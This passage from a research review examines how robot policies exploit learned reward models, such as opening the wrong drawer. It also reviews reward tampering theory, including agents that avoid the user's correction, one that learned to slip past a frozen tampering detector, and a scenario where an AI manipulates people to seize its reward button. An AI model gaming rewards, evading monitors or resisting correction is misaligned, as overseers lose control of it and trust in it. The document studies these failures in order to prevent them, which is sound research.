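| Robometer's final success score | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer raised the success rate from 17% to 27%, but it also raised the share of episodes in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer from 14% to 25%. A team that tracked only success would miss the second increase and might consider the training a success. The wrong-drawer share rose in all five Robometer runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 percentage points. The task, the starting policy and the learning algorithm were the same for every reward, so the difference in results must come from the reward.

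Even the successes were less clean. Over eight runs with Robometer, about half of the gain in success came from episodes in which the robot opened both drawers, compared with about a quarter with the true signal.

Another experiment, with a different cabinet layout and starting policy, shows where the extra wrong-drawer failures came from. Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training with Robometer. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes, and another 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. Training mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened a drawer, often the wrong one.

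The researchers then took policies trained in simulation and ran them on a physical Franka arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each condition had 120 trials, split among three training runs for each reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

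On the physical robot, the clearest effect of training with Robometer was that the robot opened the wrong drawer more often. The difference between the two trained groups was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. The rise in success is small enough to be chance.

None of these policies was trained on the physical robot, so the trials show only that the mistake carries over from simulation. Robometer's scores for the real videos suggest that training on real images could also produce it. In the initial policy's videos, wrong-drawer failures scored 0.59 on average, higher than the 0.34 for successes. The average over all trials was 0.10.

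### Predictions for a stacking task

Some of the drawer results came before the explanation, so Luo and colleagues tested the rule on another simulated task and made their predictions before training. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose between the cubes mainly by position. When the researchers swapped them, it tended to reach for the same place and pick up the other cube.

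When this policy stacks the decoy, it would otherwise mostly have stacked the right cube, so the relevant comparison is between the scores for those two outcomes, not with the average of all episodes. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, position affected the score more than which cube was stacked. With the decoy in the second position, the decoy scored 0.67 and the target 0.55. After the cubes were swapped, the target scored 0.73 and the decoy 0.52.

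| Placement | Prediction for decoy stacks | Before training | After training with Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | More | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, with near-red and blue decoys in different episodes | No increase | 18% | 0% |

The true signal removed decoy stacks in all three placements. Robometer also raised success to 88% in the second placement and 84% in the third. The same reward model therefore worked very well or very badly depending on where each cube was placed.

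The third placement tests the account in more detail. Robometer gave stacks of the blue decoy low scores, at 0.17 or less, but scored the near-red decoy higher than the target. If the policy could learn a separate habit for each colour, near-red mistakes should have increased. Luo and colleagues assumed instead that the policy would choose one position for both colours, and that the low scores for blue stacks would determine that position. The results matched this prediction.

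The test also shows that the choice of comparison matters. In the second placement, decoy stacks scored 0.52 and the average over all episodes was 0.34. Applying the drawer version of the rule there would have given the wrong prediction, that decoy stacks would increase, when in fact training removed them.

All this evidence comes from two simulated tasks and one physical task. Each policy was built for a single task and started out weak, and some experimental conditions had only three training runs. The researchers looked for only one kind of mistake, a correct action on the wrong object. The same mechanism probably applies to other mistakes that look like progress, but how often it matters in homes or factories is unknown.

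### Why high overall accuracy missed the problem

Before training, Robometer seemed to score this task well overall, but it could barely distinguish successes from wrong-drawer failures. In the initial policy's episodes, it scored a random success above a random failure 85.0% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer failure, that fell to 53.9%, close to chance.

The overall figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failed episodes, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 were other failures, which Robometer separated from successes 91.4% of the time:

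$$\frac{72}{424}\times0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times0.914\approx0.850$$

Robometer's overall figure would still have been 0.76 if it had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had ranked them all correctly. A value of 0.85 therefore gives little information about the mistake that training later amplified.

Robometer's scores reflected the type of task but not which drawer the instruction named. Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell almost to zero. But with "open the top drawer", the average score for episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, while the average for episodes in which it opened the top drawer stayed at about 0.60. RoboReward-8B also scored middle-drawer episodes higher when the instruction named the top drawer.

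Even a very low average error would not rule out such behaviour. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues study *regret*, the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. They show that a sufficiently low average error on the test data guarantees low regret, provided the data covers every situation. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic datasets for which a reward model meets that level and still allows training to produce a policy with high regret. They also show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

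Suppose 0.5% of the test clips show a robot failing its task by opening the top drawer. A reward model scores these clips 1 instead of 0 and makes no other errors, so its average error is 0.005. A policy could then open the top drawer every time, earn full reward and never complete the task. Ruling this out would require an average error below 0.005, or an even lower one if such clips were rarer. The guarantee is therefore hard to use in practice, because nobody can tell how small the error must be without knowing how rarely the data shows the behaviour that training might find.

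Fluri and colleagues' theorem describes a worst case, in which an error can go unnoticed because the test data rarely shows it. The drawer experiments were an ordinary case, and the wrong drawer opened in 14% of episodes, often enough to measure Robometer's error on these failures. The overall figure hid that error because it combined them with other failures that were more common and easier to recognise.

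### Why more accurate reward models often train better robots

These results seem to conflict with the strong correlation that Lee and colleagues found between a scorer's accuracy and the success of policies trained on its scores. *Robometer* reports a similar pattern among versions of its own model. On two simulated tasks, the versions that ranked attempts better also trained policies faster. Policies trained with the full version needed a quarter to half as much practice as those rewarded only for success.

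Both findings are about how often, or how soon, the robot succeeds. The success rate also rose with the learned rewards in the drawer experiments. Most early failures achieve little, and a model that scores them below successes gives the policy a useful signal, which can raise the success rate even if the model can't tell one drawer from another. To predict a particular mistake, designers need to know how the model scores it compared with the rest of the policy's behaviour.

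The restricted experiments with 24 noise patterns support this. Across the drawer runs with Robometer, the later change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between their average score and the overall average. It had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy at ranking successes above wrong-drawer failures.

Accuracy is also an incomplete guide because a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly compared with a much less accurate one, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in their work on language models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* This happens when *reward variance* is low, meaning that the model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to do. For example, a drawer model that gives every success 0.51 and every failure 0.50 ranks them perfectly, but with $\beta=1$ the reweighting formula would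 raise a success rate of 17.2% only to 17.3%. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would widen the gap, so Razin and colleagues put rewards on a common scale before comparing models in their experiments. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that trains one policy well may train another badly.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which scoring errors matter. An error on an outcome that scores below the policy's initial average is usually harmless, because training makes that outcome rarer anyway. The drawer policy's initial average is 0.32, so it would matter little whether Robometer scored a missed handle 0.10 or 0.20. The score of 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer is above the average and can do harm.

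One measure of accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answers all score below the policy's average. Researchers tested it by training four language models, each with 13 different reward models. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with how much the language models improved stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it isn't enough for choosing a reward model with confidence.

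Shang and colleagues also found that some scoring errors speed up learning. If a robot often opens a drawer halfway but very rarely opens it fully, training can stall for a long time when the half-open drawer gets a fairly high score. Wrongly scoring it zero could lead to full success sooner. In their experiments, a language model had to meet two requirements at once, and partial credit could lead it to learn only one if that one was much easier at the start. But partial credit helped Lee and colleagues' simulated robots. The results are compatible, since partial credit is most useful when the robot rarely succeeds but partial success leads naturally to the full task.

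### A check before training

The rule uses only the initial policy's episodes, so designers can apply it before they train anything. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the initial policy from a fixed set of starting conditions.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

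This took between 120 and 512 episodes in their experiments, at most about a tenth of the number in one training run. If each episode were ten seconds of video, a person could watch all 512 in about an hour and a half.

The check was right in all nine cases tried, five with drawers and four with stacking. Seven of the nine predictions were made before training. The table shows the drawer cases.

| Reward | Average score, wrong drawer | Average score, all episodes | Wrong-drawer failures before and after |
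|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
| Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |

The check predicts the direction of the change but not its size. The gap between the two scores was 0.29 for Robometer and 0.07 for its published recipe, yet failures grew by almost the same amount in both cases. This is unsurprising because the rewards use different scales and the learning algorithm rescales them during training.

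The check also works only for mistakes that somebody has thought of in advance or noticed in the videos, and labelled separately. It needs enough examples too, since 120 episodes may not include a rare mistake. The check can't detect behaviour that appears only after hours of training, so designers would have to repeat it with later versions of the policy.

### Rewards that ignore the wrong object

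If the check predicts trouble, designers can change the reward, for example to a success classifier trained for the task. Luo and colleagues fitted a small one to 384 drawer episodes with labels from the simulator, including episodes by policies that had already trained on learned rewards. It gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12. On this one task, training the second starting policy on the classifier raised success by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer, a general model trained on a million videos, and did not increase wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no further benefit.

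Their other solution needs no outcome labels. After each simulated episode, the system resets every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, these images show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still shut, so the episode gets a low score.

With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same as with the true signal. In the stacking placement where Robometer had raised decoy stacks to 69%, there were no decoy stacks after training on the edited images, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary training with Robometer.

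Two further experiments help explain why the method works. Rendering the scene again without moving the objects back did not remove the mistake, so the improvement came from resetting them. The researchers also tried setting the reward to zero whenever another object moved more than a millimetre. That rule was too strict for the drawer task, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer. Training with it reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

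Re-rendering requires a simulator and a correct list of the objects named in the instruction. It can also hide damage. If the robot knocks over a glass while opening the middle drawer, the re-rendered scene that Robometer scores shows the glass upright. The reward then gives the robot no reason to avoid the glass, so designers would need to add a separate penalty for knocking it over.

### Weaker optimisation

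Designers can also stop training earlier or strengthen the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. In the experiment with the second starting policy, after 10 of the 40 rounds of training with Robometer, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 0.7. The increases were 3.1 and 2.0 points after 20 rounds, and 8.4 and 3.8 after 40. Stopping early would therefore have prevented some wrong-drawer failures, but most of the improvement in success would have been lost.

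In the reweighting formula, too, raising $\beta$ makes every change smaller, but an outcome with an above-average score still becomes more likely. Distance from the initial policy doesn't explain the mistakes either. Policies trained on the success classifier moved slightly further from their starting point than those trained on Robometer, but they didn't open the wrong drawer more often.

Weaker optimisation is more useful where strong optimisation would reduce success, as in the two restricted runs that ended with more than 50 wrong-drawer failures out of 64. If successes score above average at first, they will become more common for a while before the highest-scoring mistakes replace them. The designers then need to measure true success to know when to stop training.

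### Scoring movements instead of scenes

A progress score can stay high after the robot drops an object near the goal. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the change over the most recent half-second. Its reward model was trained only on successful demonstrations by robots and people.

The model represents each image as a list of numbers that describe its visual features. From the instruction and four earlier images, it predicts how those features would change over the next half-second if the task were going well. It then compares this prediction, $v$, with the change that actually occurred, $u$:

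$$m=e^{-\left|\log(\|u\|/\|v\|)\right|},\qquad r=\cos(u,v)\,m-0.3\,(1-m)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The factor $m$ is 1 if they are the same size and falls if the real change is too small or too large. The reward is 1 for a change of the right size in the right direction. If the change is in the right direction but half the expected size, $m$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.35. The reward is about −0.3 if almost nothing changes when something should, and −1 if a full-sized change occurs in the opposite direction.

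Zhang and colleagues compared Dream2Reward with Robo-Dopamine, a progress model, on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Over five runs per task, policies trained with Dream2Reward succeeded almost every time, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither task. For the microwave task, the researchers rescaled each model's reward to between 0 and 1 and compared it with the true success rate late in training. The average gap was 0.001 for Dream2Reward and 0.222 for Robo-Dopamine. Among the policies that Robo-Dopamine scored in its top fifth, the true success rate was 0.5%.

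That is strong evidence that the robot could exploit Robo-Dopamine's score more easily on this task. It doesn't show an advantage over Robometer, which Zhang and colleagues did not run in this test. Robo-Dopamine can also use a goal image and several cameras, but here it received a single camera view.

A test on a physical robot compared Robometer with other methods on four tasks, such as putting a cucumber on a plate and inserting a package into a bag. Each reward model scored the same 100 recordings per task, and these scores trained a second network that guided a shared policy. In 200 trials per method, the robot succeeded 34.5% of the time with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer, 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 17% with imitation alone. Dream2Reward did best on every task, but if it and Robometer were equally good, a gap at least this large between them would still appear about one time in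 six. A policy that learns from fixed recordings also has less chance to discover and repeat a scoring error than one that practises against the reward.

It is still unclear whether this approach would stop a robot from opening the wrong drawer. Dream2Reward does use the instruction. Without it, the chance that the model scored a random success above a random failure fell from 0.95 to 0.80. But pulling out the upper drawer is as smooth and purposeful as pulling out the middle one, so the reward would be low only if the model predicted the correct drawer's movement precisely enough to distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their robots acted on the wrong object. Luo and colleagues' check could provide an early answer, since it would need only Dream2Reward's scores for the initial policy's drawer episodes.

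## Which signals are most open to exploitation

A policy that trains against a frozen reward model can exploit the same scoring mistake in thousands of episodes, as the wrong-drawer results showed. A robot that gets its reward from a button on the table might learn to press the button itself. A robot that only imitates demonstrations receives no score to exploit.

Undeserved reward can come about in three ways:

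- *Finding a scorer's mistakes.* The scorer receives an accurate recording and misjudges it, as when Robometer gives a high score for opening the wrong drawer.
- *Misleading a person.* The person judges sensibly from what they can see but ends up with a false belief, as with the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object.
- *Tampering.* The robot changes the camera, the person or the device that produces the reward, for example by turning the camera towards a drawer that is already open.

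Four things mostly determine which of these forms of exploitation a signal allows: whether anything scores the policy's new behaviour, whether that scorer learns from the new behaviour, how much of the scene it sees, and whether the robot can reach or influence the scorer.

| Signal | Who scores new behaviour | What the scorer sees | Scorer's mistakes | Misleading a person | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
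| Stored action labels | Nobody | – | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Stored success labels, used to choose episodes to imitate | Nobody | – | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Success classifier with new negatives | A classifier that keeps learning | Camera images, often cropped | Open until the next update | Open if people supply labels | Open if the robot can reach the equipment |
| Frozen reward model | A model that no longer learns | Camera images | Open throughout | Closed | Open if the robot can reach the equipment |
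| Live human scores | A person | The room or a live video | Open, especially if the algorithm adds up praise | Open | Open if the robot can reach or influence the person |
| Comparisons made from video | A reward model that learns from a sample of clips | Short clips | Open between updates | Open | Open if the robot can reach the equipment |
| Reward button within reach | A person | The room | Open, as for live scores | Open | Open |

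For today's robot arms, a frozen reward model is probably the easiest scorer to exploit, because the robot doesn't have to reach anything or fool anyone, and nobody corrects the model. A person watching would notice most times the robot opened the wrong drawer, and in Lee and colleagues' small physical test, policies trained on a person's rewards did somewhat better than policies trained on a model's. A button within reach becomes the greater danger once a robot can work out what the button does. Apart from one simulated comparison of how often agents tamper, this ranking rests on argument and on separate experiments with different tasks.

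### Labels that a robot can't change

Suppose the drawer robot learns from $N$ recorded images, where image $o_n$ comes with the demonstrator's movement $a_n$. Imitation looks for the policy that minimises

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi(a_n\mid o_n)$$

The recordings stay the same whatever the policy does. Reinforcement learning instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(o)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the scorer and the policy determines which observations reach it. A policy can raise its reward by producing observations that the scorer overrates. It has no comparable way to lower its imitation error, because no movement of the arm will alter a recording from last week.

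A policy can still learn the wrong rule from stored labels. If the middle drawer was always 70 centimetres above the floor in the training data, the policy may learn to pull whatever handle is at that height, and it will open the wrong drawer of a taller cabinet. But the robot gets no extra reward for this mistake, so training doesn't make it more common the way training with Robometer did. The same is true of stored success labels if designers use them only to choose which episodes the policy imitates.

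That protection ends when designers train a model on the labels and use its output as the reward. The robot still can't change the labels, but it can reach situations that no label covers. The model's output then acts as a new label, and the robot's behaviour determines which situations receive one. A robot trained only on old recordings can still exploit the reward model if that model scores the recordings, as Cabi and colleagues found.

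Training in rounds is an intermediate case. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) argue that the risk of tampering arises when a system acts in the same environment that computes its rewards. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that collect data and learn in separate phases. RECAP works this way, with new human labels in each round. If the robot happens to hide a crease under a folded shirt and the person marks the episode as a success, the next policy will learn from that example. The mistake can spread only once per round, so people have more time to notice it.

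### When feedback stops early

A scorer that keeps learning can correct a mistake only after the robot has made it and someone or something has labelled it a failure. Without those corrections, the Pong player rallied endlessly.

Christiano and colleagues normally ask for comparisons throughout training. To test whether this timing matters, they collected every comparison at the start in some runs, then kept training the policy on the resulting reward model. They typically used 5,500 comparisons for each video game, and 700 on simulated robots. A program that knew the true reward gave all the answers, so human error could not affect the results.

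*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains how reward models that captured only part of the true reward led to endless rallies in Pong. When feedback stops, the player keeps exploring, and the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations on which it has had no feedback. If it overestimates some of these rewards, training steers the player towards those situations. In Pong, hitting the ball back and forth came to earn more reward than winning or losing a point. An early player probably misses most balls, so the first clips would contain many lost points and hardly any long rallies.

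Leike and colleagues present this as what happens when human feedback ends early, although a program gave the answers in the published test. If anything, this strengthens the case for continued feedback, because even answers without mistakes didn't prevent the problem.

The same thing could happen when a robot learns to open a drawer. If people compare only clips from the first hour of training, when the arm is still moving aimlessly near the cabinet, the reward model may learn that a gripper closer to the handle is better. A later policy could reach the handle and stay there, because nobody has compared a clip of a gripped handle with one of an open drawer.

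People normally answer questions most often at the start of training. The rate falls by about half each time the number of training steps doubles, so each doubling brings roughly the same number of new answers. The reward model therefore gets many labels early and still receives some for behaviour that appears late.

Reward models can still be exploited when people provide demonstrations as well as comparisons. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined the two in nine games. The method beat imitation in seven, but the player still exploited the reward model in some cases. Continued updates to the reward model can also fail, as they did in Tien and colleagues' 50 rounds of new comparisons. Updates limit how long a robot can exploit a given mistake if the new labels are right and the model learns correctly from them.

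### Praise that pays for going in circles

Someone who scores the robot live can respond to new behaviour immediately, but even sensible, well-meant scores can teach the wrong behaviour if the learning algorithm is designed to maximise total praise.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked people to train virtual dogs to walk to a house without stepping into the garden. On a three-by-three grid of tiles, a path led up the left side and along the top to the house in the top right corner, and the garden filled the other four tiles. After each step, the person chose a response on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to 1 (a few treats), with scolding at −0.5 and praise at 0.5.

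In the first experiment, 39 people scored all 24 possible steps, each taken by a different dog. The researchers added up each person's scores for a six-step loop that follows the path for three steps, cuts down through the garden for two and returns to the start. People typically punished the two steps through the garden and rewarded the other four. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20.

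A dog that maximised its total reward would therefore do better to keep walking round the loop than to enter the house, which ended the training. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, endless loops at the average score are worth roughly

$$\frac{1.20}{1-0.99^6}\approx 20$$

The direct route has four steps, so even a dog that received treats for every one of them would earn less than 4.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate. Praise for a step means "that was the right thing to do here", and a learner that interprets it this way will learn the intended route. If the learner instead tries to accumulate praise, it will learn to loop back and repeat praised steps. A plain bonus for gripping a drawer handle has the same fault, because the robot can collect it again by letting go and regripping.

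The dogs in these experiments followed a script, so none of them learned to go in circles. The loops show what a reward-maximising learner would do with the scores people gave. In a fuller 2019 article, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues calculated the best policy for each person's scores. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy for 38 of the 39 people returned to a tile it had already visited.

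Sixteen participants mostly rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could have collected rewards just by walking back and forth. The participants could have foreseen this, since 35 of the 39 said, when asked, that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no response at all.

People reduce their praise as a learner improves, but slowly. In another experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog that seemed to get better over a week and then walked the loop on the eighth day. Of these, 24 still gave the loop a positive total, and the average was 0.67. When 41 other people first saw seven days of perfect behaviour, the average fell to 0.19, which could be due to chance. They still rewarded correct steps along the path, so other loops may still have produced a positive total.

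In a third set of experiments, people trained real learning algorithms. Some algorithms maximised the feedback, while others treated it as a signal about the right action. Across all three sets, Ho and colleagues report that people were strongly biased towards using feedback to communicate. The learners appeared on screen as dogs or children, so people may treat a robot arm differently.

If a person praises a gripper whenever it approaches the handle and stays silent when it drifts away, a robot that adds up future scores can keep getting praise by moving back and forth. TAMER avoids this because it doesn't add up future scores. The risk of such loops therefore depends on the learning rule as well as on the person.

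### The theory of tampering

Everitt and colleagues divide tampering into two kinds. A robot can change the *reward function*, the program that turns a recording into a number, or it can change the input to that program. The drawer robot would change the reward function by typing on the computer that calculates its reward, and would change the input by taping a picture of an open drawer over the camera lens. If it opens the top drawer because the scorer accepts any drawer, that is neither kind of tampering, since the computer and the camera both work as intended.

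It is not always clear whether a robot has tampered with its input. Designers expect a robot's camera to move, and Everitt and colleagues count a change as input tampering only if it takes the relationship between the scene and the recording outside the intended range. Whether an arm in front of the lens qualifies depends on what the designers meant to allow.

In their model, a standard reinforcement learning system maximises

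$$\sum_{t}R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

$S_t$ is the state at time $t$, and $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function at that time. An action can increase this sum by improving the state or by changing the settings. One proposed remedy is to judge every planned future by the settings in force at the present time $k$:

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

A later change to the settings can't directly raise this sum. It can still affect what the system does next, and so which states it reaches. Everitt and colleagues show the consequences in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds, but the reward function initially pays for rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change them itself. The best behaviour depends on how the agent plans:

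| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets the reward function to pay for both, then collects both |
| Uses the present settings and allows for how later changes would affect its own actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the present settings and plans as if they will never change | Lets the user correct it, then collects diamonds |

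The rock-collecting agent does not change the settings, but it also prevents the designers from fixing their mistake. The diamond-collecting agent succeeds because it does not plan around the correction. These are predictions for ideal agents in a toy world, and they assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Protecting the settings doesn't stop a robot from tampering with its camera. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the robot's belief about the state, which draws on everything it has observed so far. A robot that remembers taping a picture of an open drawer over its lens should still believe that the drawer is shut. However, the scorer must be able to read that belief correctly, a difficulty that Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrate with the diamond in the vault. Even then, the designers have to specify a good reward.

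No method can work against every kind of interference. For example, a robot can learn nothing from the recorded reward if it is the same for every action. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a general version of this result, then describes assumptions that make learning possible. One is *decoupled feedback*, in which a system receives information about situations other than the one it is in. If a broken scorer gives the maximum reward in one situation, feedback received in other situations can contradict it. The system can then learn the true reward if the corruption is limited.

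### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned decoupling into a practical training method. It uses *approval*, a judgment of how good an action is that already takes its consequences into account. At each step:

1. The policy independently draws two actions, one to perform and one to ask about.
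2. The robot performs one and requests approval for the other.
3. Training adjusts the probability of the action that the robot asked about, using the score that comes back.

Suppose pulling a drawer handle deserves a score of 1 and knocking the device that records scores deserves 0, but knocking the device adds 10 to the score recorded at that step. The policy currently chooses each action half the time.

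| Action | Average score if the robot asks about the action it performs | Average score with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the handle | 1 | 6 |
| Knock the device | 10 | 5 |

With ordinary training, only knocking the device earns the extra 10. With decoupled approval, the robot knocks the device during half the questions about each action, so both actions gain an average of 5 and pulling the handle still scores 1 higher.

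For the version that adjusts action probabilities directly, the proof follows the same idea. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of action $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount added by tampering. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The term with $c$ vanishes because $c$ doesn't depend on which action the robot asked about, and the average of $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is zero.

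Uesato and colleagues tested several signals on one task in a simulated three-dimensional world. A character collected small apples worth 1 each, and could unlock a door to reach a large one worth 10. The system stored each score as the distance between two blocks, which the character could push. An episode counted as tampering if the stored score ever differed from the true one by more than 10. Where a table cell has two figures, they are the results of two learning algorithms, always in the same order.

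| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed | 26%, 18% | 9.5, 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 12%, 6% | 11.9, 13.7 |
| Reward that the character can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Imitation, with labels that the character can't alter | 8% | 14.0 |

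A character with a secure reward gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably accidental. Decoupled approval reached that level with one algorithm and came close with the other.

Approval helped a great deal even without decoupling. Training used only the score for the current action, so the character had no incentive to seek out the blocks. It still moved them when it came across them while collecting apples.

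A character can learn to exploit a frozen detector, just as it can a frozen reward model. The detector was a network trained on examples of tampering, and the system ended an episode whenever the estimated probability of tampering exceeded 0.5. It caught every episode with tampering by an earlier character that it had not seen in training. But a character that trained against the detector learned to go back and forth between the blocks, moving each one a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

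The two actions can also become correlated during training. A policy that favours tampering both tampers more and asks for feedback on tampering more often, so tampering tends to receive the inflated scores. One of the two algorithms needs a correction for this. In a tiny test world, the corrected version preferred the right action most of the time in 98% of runs, compared with 15% without the correction and 0% without decoupling.

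The comparison is the most direct evidence here that the choice of signal changes how much an agent tampers. But a network trained on the true reward supplied the approval, each result averages only two training runs, and most runs took about 100 million steps. A real person would have to judge actions the robot never performed, which may be harder than judging a video. The proof also fails if an action can raise the score for that action alone, for example by persuading the person that this kind of persuasion is good. Decoupling also won't correct a person who would honestly approve of opening the wrong drawer.

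### A reward button within reach

In *Reward button alignment*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a future AI system with human-like general abilities that plans using a model of the world. Its designers connect the reward to a button on a wall and press it a few times while the system watches. They then promise to press it again in return for useful work.

Byrnes expects the system to want the button pressed because the press is easy to see and always comes just before the reward. Someone who has tried an addictive drug may want more of it in much the same way. The system would do the work until it found an easier way to get the button pressed, such as manipulating the person or taking control of the button. Byrnes calls training with a reward button a terrible plan, but says people will be tempted to try it.

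One objection is that the system might not stay attached to the button, since people with addictions sometimes want to stop wanting the drug or to find a better one. Byrnes answers that people have competing drives, which the designers would have switched off in this system. A system that keeps learning would also discover that other red buttons bring no reward.

Another reply cites the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which describes a robot that receives its reward right after putting rubbish in a bin. It comes to value putting rubbish away, and it avoids pressing its own reward button because doing so would change its values. Byrnes thinks both accounts can be right, because a reward button doesn't inevitably become the goal, but designers can set up the training so that it does. A third commenter thinks a system that seeks reward might be easier to manage than one with hidden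 long-term aims, especially if it seeks only the current episode's reward.

A drawer policy like the one Luo and colleagues trained learns from movements it has tried, so it would have to press the button by accident before training could reinforce pressing it. Moving the button out of the arm's reach prevents that. A system that plans might need only to see someone else press the button. Everitt and colleagues don't expect physical isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as systems become more capable.

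Designers could also hide the button, so that the reward arrives after the task without a visible press and the system has no obvious object to seize. Byrnes still expects the system to learn to value *seeming* to complete the task, and to avoid getting caught rather than avoid misbehaving. A drawer robot trained this way would try to control what the person sees.
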